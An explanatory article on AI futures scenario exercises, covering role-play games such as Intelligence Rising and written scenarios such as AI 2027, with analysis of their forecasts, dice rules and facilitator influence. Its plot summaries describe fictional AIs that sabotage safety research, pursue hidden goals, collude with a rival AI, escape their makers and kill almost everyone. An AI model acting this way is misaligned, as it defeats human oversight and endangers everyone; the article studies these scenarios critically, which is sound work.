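# Scenario narratives and role-play games about AI futures: how they are built and what they do to their audiences

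## What scenario exercises are and why people use them for AI

A scenario exercise is a structured way of working through an invented future. Some are written stories, and others are games in which people play the leaders who would have to act. In a typical game about artificial intelligence, a dozen people sit around a table for about four hours. One team plays the US president and advisers, another plays the Chinese leadership, and two more run AI companies, such as Alphabet (Google's parent) and Tencent. The teams bargain, then each commits to its moves, some public and some secret, and the person running the game describes the world two years later. The rounds continue into the 2030s, often until somebody builds an AI system with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

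The game is called Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described an early version with four such teams. RAND, a US research organisation, runs comparable games called Day After AGI. Other researchers write their scenarios as prose or build them as software. AI 2027, for example, is a story of the next few years of AI development, and the research group Modeling Cooperation has built an interactive model of AI competition.

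### The basic terms

Practitioners use the vocabulary of scenario exercises loosely. Here, a *scenario* is a course of events that someone describes as possible, with or without a stated probability. In one invented example, Alphabet starts a secret project in 2030 to build a far more capable AI system, and the US government finds out and takes control of the laboratory. A *forecast* is a claim about how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that people can later score. "There is a 10 per cent chance that the US government will take control of a leading AI laboratory before the end of 2030" is a forecast that anyone can check in January 2031. The scenario makes a poor forecast because the secret project, the discovery and the takeover must all happen for it to come true, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them.

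A *tabletop exercise* is a discussion-based game in which people play decision-makers facing an invented situation. For example, players might take the parts of the president, a company's chief executive and the head of its laboratory, and talk through what each would do. A tabletop exercise is one kind of *wargame*, which is any game in which players' decisions in a simulated conflict or competition shape what happens next. Wargames don't have to be about war, and *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) lists political crises, disaster response and technology problems among the possible subjects.

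The *facilitator* runs the game, narrates events and usually decides what the players' actions achieve, which is called *adjudication*. If Alphabet's team hides its project and the president's team sends spies to look for it, the facilitator could decide whether they find it by applying a rule (the side with more cyber power wins), rolling dice or judging what would probably happen. In larger games, a separate group of adjudicators called a white cell makes these decisions. The rest of the game depends on them, so the adjudicator's own beliefs about the world affect the result.

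After the last round, the players hold a *debrief*, in which they step out of role and say what they learned. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, the facilitator reveals whatever the teams kept hidden, and the players say which developments surprised them and which rulings they disagree with. Avin and colleagues regard this as the main check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

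Most wargaming specialists do not claim that games can predict events. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford that is building an open archive of wargames, says that games cannot predict what will happen in a crisis but can show how and why a given outcome came about. Schwabe (1994) likewise wrote in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game increases understanding.

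### From Prussian officers to AI strategy

Games are the older of the two forms. *Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, follows the wargaming historian Peter Perla in dating strategic wargames to the early 19th century, when Baron von Reisswitz and his son built a tabletop exercise to teach strategy to the Prussian General Staff.

In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions each applied the method to nuclear weapons and international politics by building a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes these as the first political-military simulations. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their game, while the social scientists held back. Hogan and Brennen treat this rivalry as the model for a distinction that still holds between quantitative and qualitative games. In quantitative games, the rules fix both the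 players' options and the consequences. In qualitative games, which include most tabletop exercises, players say in their own words what they would do and a moderator works out the result. Two groups in one organisation had studied the same problem and got opposite pictures of how leaders would behave, and neither game could show which picture was right, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world from a game.

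RAND's staff knew that their gaming method had problems. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) used three gaming experiments to consider how a game's structure affects players' decisions, and how escalation in games compares with escalation in real crises. In the same year, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued over the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in a series of internal drafts. Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

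Written scenarios also have roots at RAND. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) names the strategist Herman Kahn as a pioneer of scenario analysis in the 1960s. Planners who use the method prepare for several plausible futures, whether or not any of them is likely, rather than for a single expected one. According to the paper, Royal Dutch Shell's scenario planning helped it come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than other oil companies, and this success made the technique popular in business. But the case covers only one company in one crisis, so it cannot separate the value of the planning from luck or from other differences between the firms.

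AI strategy researchers took up role-play in July 2017. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge tried an unstructured exercise about the development of advanced AI. CSER's own project description, *Intelligence Rising*, mentions a three-person role-play from that year that "did not end well". Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher revised the free-form game for two years, and a design workshop in September 2019 produced the first tabletop version, with fixed teams and a preset chart of AI advances.

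### Why a game, for this subject

Avin and colleagues justified their choice of role-play by citing earlier writers on when it is suitable. Edward Parson had argued that it suits problems in which the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, the options are unclear, and many large organisations may have to work together. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong added that it suits situations in which large changes lie ahead and the decision-makers are in conflict. When only small changes lie ahead, a forecaster can extrapolate from the past instead of running a game. A contest between two governments and several companies over a new technology fits these conditions well.

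They also pointed to experiments by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong. Both experts and novices did badly at forecasting the decisions of parties to a conflict when they only imagined themselves in those parties' positions. Groups that took on the roles and interacted came much closer to the actual decisions. This is evidence for role-play as a method, but the researchers could compare their groups' choices with a known outcome, which nobody can yet do for a game about an AI race in the 2030s.

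Brammer and colleagues, who include Avin and Google DeepMind staff, make a more practical case. They find policy papers and roundtables often too slow or too vague for AI. They value data-driven forecasts and vivid written scenarios, but think that readers of either can avoid the messiness of human decision-making, while players have to face it. They design such games themselves and so argue as advocates, but they do identify what a game adds to a text, which is that players have to make choices and deal with the results of other players' choices.

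### Four purposes

People run these exercises for at least four reasons, and a single event often serves several of them.

Training is the most familiar reason to run these exercises. In HAIWIRE, an open-source tabletop exercise that Hogan and Brennen use as a test case, a small group faces a randomly drawn incident involving an AI system, then a series of random complications, and must work out a response to each. The incident doesn't have to be likely, because the players are practising for a kind of trouble, much as people do in a fire drill.

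Other designers want to explore what might happen. Brammer and colleagues built their game to examine how AI may affect science and society. They chose science partly because its progress depends on policymakers, funders, university researchers and company laboratories, which have different incentives and timelines, and a game can bring out the resulting tensions. Such a session produces possibilities and questions for further work.

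Testing a policy demands much more. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) ask whether military planners should build decision-support algorithms into nuclear command and control. They argue that researchers must compare play with and without the algorithms to find out whether the algorithms raise the risk of escalation. The AI case is only an illustration, but they and their colleagues have done this kind of study on low-yield nuclear weapons, using a purpose-built game called SIGNAL. They found some support for the theory that such weapons make nuclear use more likely.

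The fourth purpose is to persuade an audience that a risk is real. CSER lists three functions for the game Intelligence Rising. The first is to make radically transformative AI, the most advanced level of AI in the game, and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and companies and to students of AI governance. The other two are to pass on lessons from AI governance research and to study how these audiences think about the subject. A well-run game could make a risk feel plausible whether the risk was large or small, so its success in doing so is not evidence of how large the risk is.

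### Games that teach and games that produce evidence

In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND, proposed dividing policy games into four types, which helps to keep these purposes apart. Hogan and Brennen use the same four types and sort them by whether the designer wants to understand a problem or address it, and by whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage. The table applies each type to the invented case of Alphabet's secret project.

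| Type of game | Aim and stage | What the designer is after | The secret project as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Understand, early | Experts' mental models of a problem and how it may evolve | Officials and AI researchers play out the discovery of the project and explain what they expect the others to do |
| Alternative conditions | Understand, mature | The effect of different circumstances on decisions | Some groups play with a US–China inspection treaty in force, others without one |
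| Innovation | Address, early | Options that break with the status quo | Players look for a way in which a company could prove that it has no secret project |
| Evaluation | Address, mature | A judgement of players' actions against a standard | Officials follow an existing emergency plan, and observers judge whether they act lawfully and in time |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, summarising Bartels's work, note that all four types require the organisers to collect data. A teaching game does not. A teacher wants every group to meet the important ideas, so a good facilitator explains an unfamiliar role, steers a stalled discussion, or brings in a crisis at a useful moment. Any of these interventions would spoil a researcher's comparison between groups. Goldblum and Reddie want researchers to run the game many times, change only the feature under study, assign players to the versions at random,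 and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. They worry about white cells in particular, since adjudicators can push a game towards the result that its sponsor wants. They also write that a game played only once shows at best "a" potential future and gives no ground for calling it the most likely one.

Even a game designed to teach can teach badly. In an essay on military education, Bartels observes that experienced players can learn a great deal from one another in open role-playing games, but an instructor can hardly check everything they tell each other. Players may come away with false beliefs that the game has deeply reinforced. She therefore wants follow-up activities to correct mistakes, and thinks the format is less suitable for people new to the subject.

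### Two aims in one game

Intelligence Rising has purposes on both sides of this division. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it is meant to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of the catastrophic and existential risks of advanced AI. They class it as primarily a teaching game, but they also draw lessons for policymakers from 43 sessions.

The second aim can distort the first, because a four-hour game meant to convey a danger has to make that danger appear within four hours. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that they had sped up technological progress so that dramatic changes fall within a political horizon that players can picture. They gave three reasons: role-play works best with large and uncertain effects, leaders need to prepare in case such changes do come within decades, and a fast timeline makes "a more engaging and dramatic setting". The third reason is in tension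 with Avin's own warning about novels and films in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to think about the future of AI, that there is no obvious reason why good entertainment should also be a useful guide to the future.

The designers tell players about the fast timeline in every debrief. This may correct what the players believe, but any later count of how many sessions ended in a dangerous race will still reflect the timeline, the choice of rivals and the facilitators' rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed and facilitated the game and wrote the paper, acknowledge that they push its stories in particular directions, both openly and unintentionally.

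The two aims are still compatible. Players who care about the outcome probably think harder about their moves, and it is legitimate to explore an extreme case. But a session can only show what one group of people did on the assumption that AI advances this fast and these four parties compete for it.

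## How a written AI scenario is constructed

In a written scenario, the author makes all the important decisions, many of which players would make in a role-play game. These include what governments choose, which experiments succeed and when the story stops. No player is there to object that a president would never make a particular choice. So what a reader can learn from the story depends on how the author chose its events.

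The scenario *AI 2027* is a good example because its writers have explained many of their choices. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published it online on 3 April 2025 with notes and five supporting forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, led the work. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

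### What happens in the story

The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain, the American leader in the AI race, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. During 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems get better at coding and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, and OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human. Copies of Agent-3 do more and more of the research on its successor, so progress keeps accelerating. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person but is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using it. In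 the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, which wins the trust of the US government and armed forces and directs a fast-growing economy of robots. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange to merge, which both governments take for a peace deal, and in mid-2030 the merged system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. These models are aligned, and humans stay in control.

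### Writing forward, one period at a time

Kokotajlo had tried the method before, in "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario covering 2022 to 2026 that he published in August 2021. It grew out of his time at AI Impacts, a small think tank that, he told Sun in an interview, had held a workshop for writing short sketches of the future. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued year by year. This method prevents a writer from jumping from the present straight to a world run by machines. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called AI 2027 the "promised sequel" to the 2021 scenario.

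The AI Futures Project offers the 2021 piece as evidence that the method works. It credits Kokotajlo with foreseeing four developments more than a year before ChatGPT came out:

- chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers
- inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power while it works on a question
- sweeping US export controls on AI chips
- training runs that cost $100 million.

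These were specific claims, and few people were making them in 2021. But the project also says that the piece got many things wrong, and a success rate can't be calculated without counting the failures. The record also covers only one writer, over five years in which AI did not yet do much of its own research, while the later part of AI 2027 is about what happens once it does.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that they wrote *AI 2027* by starting at the present day, writing the period up to mid-2025, and then repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next". They were not aiming for a particular ending. When they reached one, they scrapped the draft and started over, many times, until they had a version they found plausible. The work took more than a year. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he wrote a first draft in early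 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and that Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Many features of the first draft remained in the final version.

Always answering "what would happen next" with the most likely event would have made AI 2027 far too calm. Lifland gives the example of a kind of extraordinary event that has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. The best guess for each month is that no such event happens, so an author who always follows the best guess will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three (1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67). Lifland thinks that AI 2027 probably still has too few surprises, though he also knows that critics can point to each one as improbable.

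As a compromise, the authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI systems turn out to be misaligned and how far governments get involved, and then filled in details they knew to be improbable. For example, nobody can predict exactly what an advanced AI system would want, but the authors made themselves choose goals for Agent-4, and Lifland remembers giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Other details matter much less, such as the type of contract the US Department of Defense uses to hire OpenBrain. The authors admit in a note that they are not at all confident in the type they named and wanted something specific.

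They also say that their confidence falls as the story goes on. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI begins to accelerate AI research, and they think it plausible that the year's progress could actually happen up to about five times slower or faster. From October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A reader who skips the boxed notes could miss this growing uncertainty, because the story describes the events of 2029 in the same confident present tense as those of 2025.

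### Forecasts, games and reviewers

Five supporting forecasts accompany the story. They cover computing power, the date at which AI can fully automate coding, the speed of progress after that ("takeoff"), the goals that AI systems might develop, and the security of AI companies. By Lifland's account, the story was only partly written to fit forecasts made beforehand. Dean did much of the work on computing power early, and the authors copied the results into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed hypotheses and used the one they considered most likely.

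The forecasts of dates and of takeoff came later. By then, moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029, or halving the speed of takeoff, would have meant rewriting much of the text, so the authors made few changes. The takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of the milestones. Lifland says the two forecasts otherwise serve mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. The 2027 date began as Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought such AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. By the time of publication his median had moved later, and the authors described 2027 as their single most likely year.

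They also drew on the tabletop exercise they had developed. The main page says about 25 exercises informed the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives the number as "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different participants, and elsewhere counts over 30 runs in all. The exercise could help with only part of the plot. In the version the project offers to the public, play starts in April 2027 of the story, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights. Players take everything before that as given.

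More than 100 people commented on drafts of AI 2027, including dozens of experts in AI policy and technology. The acknowledgements include Yoshua Bengio, who has publicly recommended the scenario, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI. A separate forecasting group, FutureSearch, made its own estimates of dates, takeoff and company revenue. AI 2027 also offered money to critics: $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the writing team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. This is a lot of scrutiny for a story, although the team alone decided which comments to act on, and the people it thanked did not necessarily agree with the result.

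### How one number got into the story

Most of the plot of AI 2027 depends on one quantity, the AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up AI research. If the multiplier is 4, the fictional company OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with its AI systems as it would in four weeks without them. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips. It rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September.

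The March figure is for Agent-3, the first "superhuman coder". Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning in *Takeoff Forecast*. By their definition, such a system does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and the company can afford to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. They suppose that the coding in research would then go about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

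To estimate the overall effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways in which plentiful coding labour could help and guessed a range for each. Concentrating computing power on the most important project might speed research up by 1.5 to 3 times. Smaller experiments might add a factor of 1.2 to 2, less waste from bugs another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5. Against this, copies of one system would share the same blind spots, which they represented as a factor of 0.8 to 1. Taking the middle of each range (the geometric mean) and multiplying gives

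2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation also gave 5.8, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.4 to 10. They considered reasons the true value might be higher or lower, chose 5, and wrote that "this is just a guess".

In the story, however, the multiplier is 4. In a footnote there, Kokotajlo and Lifland call this an "uncertain best guess" that rests on the same forecast, and they do not explain the difference. By the time the number reaches the reader, it stands in a passage that mixes calculation, judgement and invention:

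| In the passage for March 2027 | How the authors arrived at it |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain and Agent-3 | Invented |
| Two technical breakthroughs that make Agent-3 possible | Conjecture, building on published research |
| 200,000 copies of Agent-3 running at once | Calculated from guesses about the model's size and its share of OpenBrain's computing power (6 per cent) |
| Coding at 30 times the speed of the best human | Part of the definition of a superhuman coder |
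| Progress on algorithms 4 times as fast | Estimated, close to the 5 in the forecast |
| The date | Chosen, within the year that the authors considered most likely |

The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the best human researcher's whole job, not only the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland again listed effects and multiplied them, which gave a multiplier of 417. They thought this was too high, so they turned to surveys of researchers. They adjusted the answers in two ways, got 26 and 24, and settled on 25, the figure in the story for August 2027. The surveys were small: an informal Twitter poll with 185 responses, a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, a set of questions to eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a survey from somebody else's report with five respondents.

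The same technique gave an estimate for the coder that the authors more or less kept, and one for the researcher that they judged to be about 17 times too high. They list this among the reasons to think that 5.8 may be too high as well. The calculation is still useful because a critic can see each guess and replace it. But its inputs are still guesses, and the authors relied on their sense of what was reasonable to decide when to believe the result.

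A story also cannot convey a forecast's uncertainty. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median date for superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) at April 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In the story it arrives in December 2027, four months before that median. Some of the gap may come from the forecast's assumption that computing power for training stays fixed. Even so, someone who read only the story would not learn that the forecast's range included a wait of more than 70 years.

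The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. The project attributes much of the change to lower estimates of the multiplier, or how much AI speeds up research, before coding is fully automated.

### Why there are two endings

The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending of "AI 2027" first, following what it considered most plausible. It then went back to the committee's vote and wrote a branch in which people keep control. The project invented both the committee and the margin of its vote, which is 6–4 in each version. Two members changing sides therefore makes the difference between extinction and survival.

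Lifland says the authors added the second ending because they wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were, and they hoped to reach more kinds of readers. They thought the race ending was more likely than the slowdown, and Lifland agrees that humanity has to get lucky in several places for the slowdown to end well.

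They say that they wrote both endings for "predictive accuracy", not as advice, and that they do not endorse many of the choices in either one, although they prefer slowing down to racing. The project made recommendations later. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries.

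### Scenario scrutiny

The project now recommends a similar exercise, called "scenario scrutiny", to people who propose AI policies. The advocate of a policy writes a concrete story in which somebody adopts it, and continues the story until the policy has succeeded or failed. The rationale is that a plan stated in general terms can leave out steps without anyone noticing. For example, to turn "If an AI system shows signs of misalignment, the company should pause" into a story, the writer has to decide who notices the signs, how convincing they are, who has the authority to pause, what rival companies do in the meantime and what would allow work to resume. If the writer cannot find a believable answer to one of these questions, the plan may have a gap there.

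The slowdown ending is the best example. In the published version, a pause of a few months gives OpenBrain enough time to solve the alignment problem. The authors also wanted an ending that worked if the problem took much longer. Lifland says they tried for a while to write one but could not produce anything that seemed realistic. A long pause required the US, China and the companies to behave in ways the authors did not find believable. They took this as evidence of how hard the politics would be.

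A smaller example in the published text comes in December 2027 of the slowdown branch, when American and Chinese diplomats discuss an agreement to limit AI development. The AI Futures Project describes four ways each side could check on the other: spying, switching off chips under inspection, building monitoring devices into the hardware, and AI-powered lie detection. It judges that the technical obstacles could be overcome. A policy paper on verification could have stopped there, but the scenario also covers what the governments decide. They still do nothing, because neither wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the methods enough.

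Scenario scrutiny can fail because an author can get past any gap by inventing a convenient event, such as the Chinese leadership changing its mind overnight. It can also mislead in the opposite way, because writers who cannot imagine how a treaty would come about may simply know too little about diplomacy. The technique is therefore better at raising questions than at answering them, and it works best when people who disagree with the author can write their own versions.

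David Abecassis, who gave early feedback on AI 2027, wrote an alternative branch. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), two other American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain, whereas AI 2027 has a single dominant company. It also questions the part of the slowdown ending in which OpenBrain finds out that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Because AI 2027 is so specific, the newer scenario can state exactly which assumptions it changes.

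### One future or several

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mostly argument. Its middle part tells the story of Sable, an invented AI system that escapes from the company that made it and eventually causes human extinction. The story is meant to make one possible route to extinction imaginable, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events will follow it. They argue that the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, just as a spectator can be sure a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing the moves.

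An implausible event therefore counts against AI 2027, whose authors were trying to get the course of events roughly right. But if a critic calls Sable's escape implausible, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a smarter system would find another way. Their case depends on the general arguments in the rest of the book, and the story adds no separate evidence for them.

Other organisations write several futures side by side. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios built around two main variables. One is whether automated research leads quickly to fully autonomous, general-purpose AI or progress levels off and produces narrower tools. The other is whether a single actor dominates development or many compete. Each scenario splits into two endings and comes with a section on its assumptions. The UK's Government Office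 for Science also used this format in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), which has five scenarios set in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints.

| | AI 2027 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of futures | One path with two endings | One | Five, each with two endings |
| Guidance on likelihood | A most likely year, and numerical ranges in the supporting forecasts | Extinction as the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods; no odds for the route | A list of assumptions for each scenario |
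| Level of detail | Month by month through 2027, with figures for chips, speed-ups and votes | A continuous story about one AI system | Separate storylines that differ in the pace and concentration of AI development |
| Intended reader | A wide audience, including experts whom the authors invite to disagree | The general public | Policymakers |

AI 2027 has two endings but is close to a single-path scenario, because they split only in October 2027, after the superhuman coder, the theft by China and the misalignment of Agent-4. Automated coding greatly speeds up research in both endings, so a reader who doubts that it will has no alternative to follow. CFG treats whether this speedup happens as one of its two main variables, so the same reader can follow a future in which progress levels off.

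Having five storylines helps with planning because an official can ask whether a proposed law would still make sense if progress were slow, or if one company controlled the technology, without first deciding which will happen. But it leaves less room to develop each storyline, and a reader who sees five futures without probabilities may treat them all as equally likely. A single long path lets the author follow causes much further, for example from a stolen model to a closer race and then to a committee that is afraid to slow down, but it leaves out every future in which the theft fails.

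## How the role-play games work

In a role-play game, the players make some of the decisions that an author would make in a written scenario. The designers make others when they write the rules, and the facilitator makes the rest during the session. This split affects what people can learn from the result. If a session ends in war, the players may have wanted one, but the cause may also be a number on a card or a hurried ruling by the facilitator.

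Intelligence Rising gives players, rules and facilitator a large share each. RAND and the AI Futures Project have divided the work differently.

### The teams and their choices

In the first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues gave each of the four teams two characters. The United States and China each had a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory. Players received sheets with key facts about their organisation and character. Later sessions usually had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three.

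After negotiating in each two-year turn, every team chooses its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Once all the teams have committed, the facilitator works out the results at the same time. A team that has promised to stop its research must therefore decide whether to keep that promise before it knows whether its rivals are keeping theirs.

Each team takes two policy actions a turn. An action can be anything the players can put into words, such as a tax on AI companies, a treaty, a hacking operation or a campaign to hire a rival's researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that this limit creates an "attention economy". A government that spends one action on a treaty and the other on espionage has no action left that turn to address unemployment at home.

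Four scores show what a team can bring to these actions:

- Hard power is military force.
- Soft power is influence, which a team can use to shape public opinion, attract researchers or get laws passed.
- Cyber power serves for hacking and for defence against hackers.
- The budget pays for new staff and for increases in the other scores.

Separately, the team assigns its AI researchers, counted in units of "talent", to projects. Teams can keep a policy action or a research assignment secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. But at least one of a team's two actions must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the rules.

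According to the slides, a game has four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each. In the first round, teams have ten minutes to get into character, agree on a strategy, choose two actions and place their researchers. The time pressure is deliberate, because Avin and colleagues wanted players to experience making such decisions quickly and with little information.

### Research, cards and dice

Players can propose any policy, but they can develop only the technologies that the designers laid out in a technology tree. A team has to complete the earlier advances before it can attempt the later ones. The tree currently has two lanes. One covers language and models of how the world works. The other covers reinforcement learning (in which an AI system learns by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments.

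The last of the four levels offers two systems that count as radically transformative AI. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single system that acts on its own goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of a large collection of specialised AI services that can together do what a general system could.

Dice decide whether research succeeds. In the 2019 version a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project, and the slides for players specify six-sided dice on which a 5 or a 6 is a success. Each die therefore succeeds one time in three. If a single success is enough to complete the project, a team with *n* units of talent on it has a chance of

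1 − (2/3)ⁿ.

That comes to 33 per cent with one unit, 56 with two, 70 with three and 91 with six.

A team that succeeds at a project earns a card that improves its scores. The slides give three examples from the first level of the language lane. "General Language Model" is a research paper worth one unit of talent. It makes two other cards possible: a product, "Prompt Continuation", worth one point of budget, and a capability, "Automated Propaganda", worth one point of soft power. A team with two units of talent that publishes the paper has three for its next project. This raises its chance of success from 56 to 70 per cent, so the leader tends to pull further ahead.

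Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they modelled the talent rule on Google DeepMind in 2019, when the laboratory had many of the best researchers and their breakthroughs attracted more. They add that computing power has since become a dominant factor in who leads. The game still captures how an advantage can lead to further advantages, but none of its four scores measures computing power, so a team that wants to hold back a rival by cutting off its supply of chips has to do so through a policy action.

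Later versions of the game also include preset "concerns", which are harmful consequences of particular AI products that players can try to reduce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that, unless governments act early, the companies race ahead and generate concerns that the governments then have to deal with. The designers expected a government team that does not plan ahead to spend the session reacting to one problem after another.

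### How a game ends

A team wins if it keeps one of its scores three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if a team completes either technology without sufficient safety measures.

The slides include no way for all four teams to win together. Players can agree on a treaty and stick to it, but the treaty doesn't win them the game, and a team that is three points behind has a reason to break it. One player in the game described below later asked for a version with a cooperative way to win. Because the rules make the game a contest with one winner, a race between the teams is weak evidence that people would choose to race without such rules, though real governments might also see the future of AI as that kind of contest.

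When a team completes AGI or CAIS, a final dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe, with better odds if the teams have done more safety research. The roll can be the most important moment of the session, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention small variations in how each of them, as facilitators, decided how safe an advanced system was.

### One turn with numbers

The facilitator and players of one online game wrote down what they remembered of it, including some of the scores. Two players represented the United States, and one player each represented China, Alphabet and Tencent.

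Early in the game, the four teams signed an agreement to stop research on new AI capabilities and share research on safety. The US team would police Alphabet, and the Chinese team would police Tencent. Two things then weakened the agreement. The facilitator pointed out that companies nobody was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony, would continue their research, and the Chinese team had quietly built up its cyber power until it was close to winning under the three-point rule.

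To stop that, the US team agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, which unlocked the AGI card. The other teams were appalled, and China decided to attack.

Some of the figures for what followed come from the players' account. The rest are invented, and marked as such, so that the whole turn can be worked through. The chances for China and Alphabet assume that a player rolls one die for each point of power or talent and succeeds if at least one die shows a 5 or 6.

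| Move | Figure | Origin of the figure | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| China strikes Alphabet's headquarters | 3 hard power | Players' account | 70 per cent |
| China damages Alphabet's servers and blocks a US military response | 7 cyber power | Players' account | 94 per cent |
| The US team offers to join a coalition led by China | A roll of 10 on a ten-sided die | Invented; a player recalls only a "very low probability" | 10 per cent |
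| Alphabet tries to complete AGI with all its researchers | 6 talent | Invented | 91 per cent |
| Alphabet tries to complete AGI after the attack | 1 talent | Players' account | 33 per cent |

China's attack worked and the American offer failed. The facilitator ruled that Alphabet had lost most of its researchers in the attack, which left it one unit of talent for AGI. Alphabet rolled for AGI and failed. On these figures, the attack cut its chance of success from 91 to 33 per cent. Both numbers follow from the size of Alphabet's team and the rule about fives and sixes, not from how hard AGI is to build.

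If Alphabet had succeeded, the safety roll would have come next. Suppose the facilitator had judged the existing safety research good enough for a 70 per cent chance of passing, another invented figure. Alphabet's overall chance of completing a safe AGI would then have been 0.33 × 0.7, or about 23 per cent, and the chance of a disaster for everyone 0.33 × 0.3, or about 10 per cent. The player accepted a gamble of this kind because he thought Alphabet had the most researchers and had done the most safety work, so if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be Alphabet.

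In the end China won. It chose CAIS over AGI, spent years checking that the system was safe and passed the final roll on a ten-sided die.

### What the facilitator decides

The facilitator has a large say in these results, even though the dice make them look mechanical. In the strike on Alphabet, China has three dice and a 70 per cent chance of at least one success. If the facilitator had called the strike difficult and asked for two successes, the chance would have dropped to 26 per cent. Players can see how the dice land, but they may not think to question how many successes an action needs.

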